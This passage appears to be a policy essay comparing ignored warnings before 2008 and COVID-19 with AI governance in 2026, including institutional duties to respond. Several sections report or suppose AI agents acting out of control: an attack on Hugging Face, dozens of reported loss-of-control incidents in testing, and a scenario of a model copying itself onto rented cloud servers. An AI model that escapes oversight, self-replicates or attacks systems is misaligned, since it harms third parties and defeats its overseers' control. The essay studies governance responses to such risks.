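King disagreed, telling the Lords committee that the division of work was unambiguous. The Treasury pointed out that countries with quite different structures had suffered in the same crisis. Both have a point about Northern Rock, which the FSA was plainly responsible for supervising and supervised badly. The committee's criticism applies better to the risk that many banks were taking together. John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, said that in future someone at the regulator should have an explicit obligation to look out for such risks.

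### *A World at Risk*

The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check how ready the world was for health emergencies. Its first report, *A World at Risk*, appeared in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of COVID-19 cases.

The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease as deadly as the 1918 influenza could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and it found that the world was not prepared. Governments spent heavily during outbreaks and lost interest afterward. The board reviewed the recommendations that followed the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and reported that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

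*A World at Risk*, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 report, called for seven urgent actions and named who should take each, including heads of government, donors and the UN. It also listed signs of progress to look for by September 2020. The board could not make anyone meet that date, and by then official counts put COVID-19 deaths at nearly a million. In its next report, *A World in Disorder*, the board wrote that the world had never before been so clearly forewarned of a devastating pandemic.

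### Crimson Contagion

From January to August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and brought it home, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The virus infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000.

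The organisers found that the federal government had no money set aside for such a response, and that American manufacturers could not meet the demand for protective equipment and medicines. The laws on who should lead were inadequate and sometimes conflicted. Officials were unsure how the health department should divide the work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and states did not know where to send requests for supplies.

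These findings went to the departments and agencies that had taken part. The public learned of them in March 2020, when *The New York Times* obtained a draft report dated October 2019 and marked not for disclosure. The White House said that it had responded to the exercise with a September 2019 executive order on influenza vaccines. The order addressed vaccines, which were only one of the problems. Also in March 2020, FEMA took over coordination of the federal response to COVID-19 from the health department.

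The health department could fix some of the faults itself, such as the confusing supply requests. Only Congress could provide the money or rewrite the laws, and the department did not have to send Congress a plan by a particular date. It also had little time, since the virus reached the United States about five months after the main exercise.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than three years before COVID-19 reached Britain, more than 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, there would be 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, and a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

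The organisers, Public Health England, concluded that the country's plans and capability were not enough to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. They drew 22 detailed lessons. Several concerned social care, including whether care homes could take patients discharged from hospitals to free up beds.

Ministers responded in 2017 by creating a board of officials from across government to improve readiness for influenza. Its work included a draft bill of emergency powers, which helped officials write the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020. But preparations for leaving the EU without a deal took staff away, and much of its work stalled. By June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22 lessons, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

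The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it and campaigners had threatened legal action. So in 2018, nobody outside government could have asked why action on a particular lesson was late.

Completing all 22 would not have made Britain ready for COVID-19, because the exercise was based on influenza and focused more on coping with an outbreak than on stopping it. Another exercise that year, Alice, used a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it was much smaller and attracted less attention.

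### What the COVID-19 inquiries found

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had produced 16 reports on preparing for pandemics since 2009. Governments had never carried out most of the recommendations. Former prime minister Helen Clark of New Zealand and former president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia chaired the panel, which WHO had convened at its members' request.

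The panel also criticised the many governments that waited to see what would happen after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and it considered February a lost month. The declaration was the strongest alarm that WHO could then give, but the advice that came with it was not binding.

The panel proposed a Global Health Threats Council of heads of state and government, so that responsibility for maintaining political commitment and holding countries to account would sit with top leaders. It also wanted WHO to be able to investigate outbreaks and publish its findings without waiting for a government's approval.

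The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covered the country's preparedness for a pandemic. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and called the structure of bodies responsible for emergencies "labyrinthine". Ministers had relied on a 2011 strategy that was already out of date, and officials had repeatedly run exercises without acting on the lessons.

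The problem went beyond a lack of responsible institutions. Under the British system one department leads on each major risk, and the health department led on pandemics. Hallett concluded that a single department could not prepare the whole government for an emergency of that size. She recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy between departments, lead in such cases.

She also recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Governments would publish the findings within three months and an action plan, stating who would do what, within six months. Findings like those from Cygnus would then get a public response by a set deadline. However, ministers have no statutory duty to accept an inquiry's recommendations. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

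### The earlier warnings under the six-question test

| Warning | Definite addressee? | Duty to record it? | Duty to assess it? | Duty to act or give reasons, and by when? | Power to act? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisers' petition | In part: officials in Washington | No | No | No | Yes, bank regulators had it | No |
| FBI's 2004 testimony | Yes, a House subcommittee | In effect, in the hearing record | No | No | Yes, Congress could require reporting | No, until the commission asked in 2010 |
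| Rajan's paper | No | No | No, though Kohn replied | No | Some listeners had it | No |
| Bank of England's reports | In part: banks and the other authorities | In effect, by publication | No express duty | No | Yes, the FSA over individual banks | In part: MPs could question the Bank and the FSA |
| *A World at Risk* | Yes, for each action | No | No | No; its September 2020 targets were requests | Yes, governments had it | Only the board, which had no powers |
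| Crimson Contagion | Yes, the agencies taking part | In effect, in a report | In effect, by the organisers | No | In part; Congress controlled money and laws | No public check |
| Exercise Cygnus | Yes, government departments | In effect, in a report | In effect, by the organisers | No legal deadline | Yes, ministers had it | In part: a board of officials, in private |

### What governments created after 2008

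Governments took these failures into account when they redesigned financial regulation. The three main new bodies all look for dangers to the whole financial system, and each can require someone to respond.

The **Financial Policy Committee**, part of the Bank of England, gained its full powers in 2013. George Osborne, then chancellor, told MPs that the old system had not worked and cited their own committee's complaint that nobody knew who was in charge, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England Debate* (2012). A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the Financial Policy Committee was meant to view the financial system as a whole and try to identify risks. It can direct Britain's two financial regulators to use certain tools, and they must obey. It can also make recommendations and require the regulators to comply or explain why not. In 2014 it recommended limiting the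 share of mortgages that were large relative to borrowers' incomes, and both regulators adopted the limit within months.

The Bank of England's stability reports now come from a body that can act on them. MPs also question its members about the reports, as the Treasury Committee did on 14 July 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). If that body misses the next crisis, it will be much harder to dispute who was responsible.

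The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the treasury secretary. It can recommend stricter standards for a financial activity. The responsible regulator must then adopt those standards, or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The council came close to using this power in 2012, when it proposed recommendations on money market funds, but the securities regulator eventually made its own reforms.

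Congress also tried to make the council's members personally accountable. Each year, every voting member must either sign a statement that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or state what more they should do. A member who signs that assurance shortly before a crisis will have trouble claiming later that others ignored the danger.

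The European Systemic Risk Board started work in 2011 with an "act or explain" rule. When it sends a recommendation to a government or regulator, the recipient must report what it has done and justify any inaction. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it tells the recipient and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, but it cannot impose a fine.

The rule applies only to the board's recommendations. The board also issues documents it calls warnings, which describe a danger without prescribing a remedy and do not trigger the duty to act or explain. In 2016 it sent warnings about housing markets to eight countries. Three years later it decided that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations, which they had to answer. A recipient of a warning therefore knows that a recommendation may follow, though possibly not for several years.

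None of the three bodies has to reply to outside warnings. If an economist like Rajan presents a paper, or a coalition collects 11,000 signatures, the duty to respond begins only after one of the bodies turns the concern into a recommendation. This filter is sensible, since regulators could not write a reasoned reply to every worried economist, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of the officials who apply it.

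In 2010 Congress gave American appraisers something closer to what their petition had lacked. It banned lenders from coercing them and provided for a national hotline for complaints about interference. The federal body that runs the hotline must refer complaints to the appropriate regulator and may follow up to learn the outcome.

### Health rules since COVID-19

Governments made less demanding promises to one another about pandemics. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, already required governments to answer WHO in one situation. If WHO hears of a possible outbreak from other sources and asks the country to verify it, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. This duty helps WHO learn about outbreaks, but it does not cover how other governments respond to WHO's warnings.

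WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but the United States rejected them. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one available in January 2020. Each country must designate an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations, and a new committee of member states will help countries carry them out. The committee can encourage and advise countries but has no power to punish them.

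The World Health Assembly adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, which commits its parties to prevention, stronger health systems and fairer access to vaccines. The agreement could not open for signature until the Assembly also adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Negotiators were to present the annex in May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The agreement explicitly gives WHO no authority to order changes in national law or impose measures such as lockdowns and travel bans.

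Neither the amended regulations nor the agreement obliges a government to explain why it has not acted on a WHO alarm. But under the regulations, a country whose measures go further than WHO recommends and significantly disrupt international travel or trade must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons. A government that closed its borders in February 2020 therefore had to justify the decision to WHO, although it would not have had to justify doing nothing.

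## Whether a missing owner explains inaction

Most of the warnings that people ignored before the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had no owner, meaning no institution had to act on them. This doesn't show that the lack of an owner caused the inaction, because some warnings with an owner have also failed to prompt action, and some without one have prompted a quick response.

### The cases in a two-by-two table

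In this table "action" means a concrete step meant to reduce the danger.

| | Action followed | Little or no action followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | The 67 NTSB recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025; the Financial Policy Committee's 2014 recommendation on large mortgages | The NTSB's recommendations on ADS-B In, before the 2025 collision; the coroner's report on Christine McDonald's death |
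| **No owner** | Claude Mythos Preview; the visa applications; the attack on Hugging Face | The appraisers' petition; the FBI's 2004 testimony; Rajan's paper; the Bank of England's 2006 and 2007 reports; *A World at Risk*; Crimson Contagion; Exercise Cygnus; the 2023 letter calling for a pause; the call for AI red lines, so far |

Some of these placements are debatable. Bank regulators did issue guidance on appraisers in 2005, and British officials completed eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. OpenAI's pause over its Astra model is not included because the company was following rules it had written and could change.

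No warning about AI appears in the top row, so the evidence on what an owner achieves comes from aviation, coroners' courts and finance, where remedies are often cheaper and better understood than they are for AI.

Counting the cases in each cell would be misleading. Official inquiries examined the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 because those disasters happened. Ignored warnings that came to nothing rarely get an inquiry, so the count would leave most of them out.

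Comparing the same institution with and without the duty is more informative. The Bank of England's reports before the financial crisis had little effect. By 2014, regulators had to follow its new committee's recommendations or explain why they hadn't, and they quickly adopted the mortgage limit it recommended that year. But this comparison probably overstates the effect of the duty, because the regulators had also lived through the crisis by then.

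In 2016, the European Systemic Risk Board issued warnings about housing that carried no duty to respond. Most of the countries that received them did too little, so the memory of the 2008 crisis was evidently not enough by itself to prompt adequate action.

### Owners that did not act

Giving a warning an owner does not guarantee action. The FAA had the expertise and the power to require ADS-B In, but it refused, and the law allowed it to. The Ministry of Justice did not reply to the coroner.

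The Federal Reserve is a harder case because it had the power to set lending standards but no duty to answer the appraisers or Rajan. Without that duty, their warnings count as having no owner. If power alone made an institution an owner, the Fed, Britain's bank supervisor and the ministers who received the Cygnus findings would all count as owners that failed to act. A missing owner would then explain very little about 2008 or COVID-19.

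The explanation therefore depends on duty, and it could become impossible to refute. After almost any failure, someone can find a duty that the responsible institution lacked. The FAA case is valuable because the duty existed and the action still did not follow.

### Responses that nobody had to make

The White House responded to Mythos in eight weeks and to the visa applications in days, though no law required either response. California took almost four months to respond to the Hugging Face attack, and the response did not come from the office that receives incident reports.

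On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He wants court orders to stop these practices and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations.

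According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

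Before the suit, a student's column in The Progressive, an American magazine, complained that companies must report AI catastrophes to California but that no government body has the power to act on the reports. That was a fair description of Cal OES but too pessimistic about the state as a whole, since a court can order a company to change its behaviour. However, the state sued long after the attack, and a regulator would ideally step in while the agents are still running.

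Besides lacking an owner, these three warnings each concerned a particular model or event, so an official could respond without first deciding whether AI in general was too dangerous. The broad warnings in open letters and scientific reports have not had comparable responses.

### Thresholds set too high

Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a high threshold can keep a warning out of the official channel. Other thresholds could have a similar effect. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are not severe or persistent enough to reach the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national.

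Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away or with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They add that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether something has crossed it, can also block action.

But pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as the same paper notes. No threshold prevented action on it, yet most of the lessons from Cygnus had not been fully acted on when COVID-19 arrived. SB 53's threshold also did not prevent Bonta from suing under other laws. Lowering that threshold would bring Cal OES more reports, but Cal OES would still have no duty to act on them.

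A high threshold may also be a result of industry pressure, since legislators pressed not to burden an industry can write a duty that seldom applies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 was weaker by the time it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

### Weak incentives and real disagreement

Trump responded differently to two of Anthropic's warnings in 2026. He signed an order on testing after the company described Mythos, but he dismissed Dario Amodei's September essay as a hoax. No institution had to act on either warning, so the lack of an owner cannot explain the difference.

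Incentives can explain the inaction. Officials could respond to Mythos by finding and fixing flaws in software that the government itself used, whereas Amodei wanted developers to slow down together, which Trump thought would help China. Disagreement about the facts could also explain it, because Mythos already existed and partners could test it, while Amodei was making a forecast.

The pandemic exercises help to separate the two explanations, because they show that inaction can happen without much disagreement about the risk. British officials designed Cygnus, ran it and wrote up its lessons, so the warning came from within government, yet the government completed few of those lessons. Preparing for a pandemic costs money now and may bring no visible benefit for decades, whereas leaving the EU had a deadline.

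Disagreement mattered more in Rajan's case. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve understood the argument and thought it was wrong. If he had had a duty to respond, he might have given much the same reply, but he would have had to defend it again as the evidence changed.

Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, gave incentives a large role in explaining inaction on AI risk in a March 2026 report. According to the report, the United States has no reason to limit its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to confidential models. Companies, in this account, resist costly rules because competition rewards secrecy and speed. The report also describes countries that cannot agree on what counts as credible evidence, so it combines both explanations for the deadlock.

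None of the major American AI developers disputes that misalignment is real and unsolved, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. They differ over how soon it could cause a disaster and whether one company should stop if its rivals do not.

### Lack of staff and expertise

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI, gets about $10 million a year. CNAS puts UK AISI's budget at about $88 million. According to Chatham House, the £100 million that the UK committed to the institute over its first two years was less than major developers spend in a week.

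Money alone does not determine whether anyone acts. UK AISI is relatively well funded, but developers have no duty to respond to its findings. The Federal Reserve had the expertise to assess the housing market in 2005 and still drew the wrong conclusion.

Lack of capacity explains the FBI's limited response to mortgage fraud and the slow progress after Cygnus better than a missing owner does. It may also help explain why the EU's thinly staffed AI Office had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, though the office may equally have been building a careful case.

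Mengesha and colleagues argue that capacity and ownership are hard to separate. A law that requires companies to report incidents assumes the recipient can work out which AI system was responsible, contain it and repair the damage. The researchers rated 13 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so a government lacking just one of them might fail.

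This small pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities the researchers had listed, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the results as tentative. The general point is still plausible. If a legislature gave Cal OES a duty to respond but no engineers, the office might reply on time but say nothing useful. If it replied honestly, legislators would at least learn that it could not do the job.

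### How good a guide are 2008 and COVID-19?

Authority over AI is divided among state, federal and European bodies, much as authority over British banks was in 2007. Many warnings about AI are also addressed to everyone, as Rajan's paper effectively was. The UN's scientific panel and UK AISI, like the board behind *A World at Risk*, can describe a danger in detail but cannot make anyone deal with it.

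The comparison is poor in other ways. Before 2008 the prominent warnings came mostly from people outside the mortgage lenders, such as appraisers, the FBI and economists. In AI a few companies both create much of the risk and publish many of the warnings. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it a month after disclosing its agents' attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

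A developer can act on its own warning immediately, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos from the public, whereas appraisers could not stop banks from lending. But the warning may also serve the developer's commercial interests, which gives officials a reason for doubt that they did not have with a pandemic exercise.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. In early 2026, the models developers used internally were about two months ahead of those available to the public, according to CNAS. With a 90-day deadline like the one for NTSB recommendations, an agency might still be writing its reply about one model while the developer was using the next. The EU's two-week deadline for qualified alerts would suit AI better.

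The largest difference is that investigators of the financial crisis knew in hindsight which warnings had been right, whereas no AI catastrophe has occurred to test the warnings about AI. After the 2023 letter, developers trained models much more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe, so the letter's warning may have been wrong, or it may have been early. The table lists the letter as a case where developers did not pause, without judging whether they should have.

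WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, may be a closer match for the AI incidents of 2026. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it eventually cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The attackers used a known software flaw, and Chatham House considers the crisis avoidable. The spread stopped when an independent researcher bought a domain name without being asked. Britain later centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

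### Preparing for an emergency

The best argument that the gap is dangerous comes from fast-moving emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect this, take charge and find the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the model down. If officials first argued over which agency was responsible, they might lose the only hours in which they could contain it.

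Researchers have found few settled plans for responding to AI emergencies. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. According to CNAS (2025), the US federal AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has authority. China has asked its government to prepare for AI emergencies, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that the country's concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development.

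Some of the proposed remedies require few resources. Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand. Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before governments are ready to sign them. An American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, for instance, was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

Britain's experience of COVID-19 is the main reason for caution about blaming inaction on a missing owner. The health department was already the designated lead for pandemics, but that was not enough. A named lead also needs authority over other departments and a duty to act before an emergency starts. Otherwise, officials will know whom to call in a crisis, but nobody will have been required to deal with the earlier warnings.

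### Keeping duties narrow

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of SB 53 because the law asks for disclosure rather than approval before release. Its article *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that legislators should build rules around demonstrated risks and use companies' reports to refine them. Experts still disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour by a model, so a strict rule written now might prohibit the wrong thing for years. Cal OES has also defended the law's narrow scope.

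*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a stronger form of this position. It describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims, so that later laws can rest on better information. The report also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since joined Cal OES.

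The narrow approach did badly on this point in 2026. If Bonta's figures are right, officials had to discover dozens of incidents through an investigation, despite a law intended to produce evidence. Even SB 53's existing duties need someone to enforce them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

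Reason Foundation worries that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality and that SB 53's computing threshold will become outdated. It cites a rule of thumb that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a developer could match it in four years with an eighth as many, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

California could keep a high threshold for incident reports and still require Cal OES to explain, within a set time, what it had done about each one. The usual objection, that officials would have too much paperwork, is much weaker when only grave incidents qualify.

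### Cooperation backed by threats

The White House prefers to work with developers. Besides the voluntary accord, it has a task force whose job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). One advantage of cooperation is that companies, which know more about their models than officials do, may speak more freely to a partner than to a prosecutor. Cooperation has also been quicker than the EU's formal process.

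The voluntary system is more forceful than it looks on paper, because companies have reasons to cooperate beyond goodwill. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

This approach gives officials power without any duty to use it. They can react strongly when a model causes problems for the State Department and ignore one that causes problems for the Philadelphia police. Outsiders will also struggle to judge the results. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The approach works best while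 the officials in charge are interested in the subject, and their successors have no obligation to take an interest.

### Several partial owners

The response to the Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence for having several bodies with overlapping responsibilities. Cal OES found that it had nothing to receive, but other bodies acted. By early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The European Commission demanded information, and Bonta sued. If Cal OES had been California's only body responsible for AI incidents, its decision might have ended the matter in the state.

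Arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose five bodies each have a 40% chance of acting on a warning. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

In practice their decisions are not independent. Each body can see the others and may assume one of them is handling the problem. Before 2008 Britain's three financial authorities each interpreted their job narrowly, and necessary work went undone. The same political pressure or mistaken belief can also affect every body at once, as confidence in the housing market did.

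Overlap among the five bodies probably works better after a visible event than before one. A break-in has a victim and a suspect, and an attorney general who takes the case can expect some credit. Acting on a scientific report that safeguards are falling behind brings no such credit, so each body can reasonably leave it to the other four.

Legislators can keep overlapping powers and still have a clear owner. They could leave every existing body free to act and require one of them to reply to a warning if the others do nothing. Britain now does something like this for financial stability. The Financial Policy Committee monitors the whole system, and the regulators keep their own powers.
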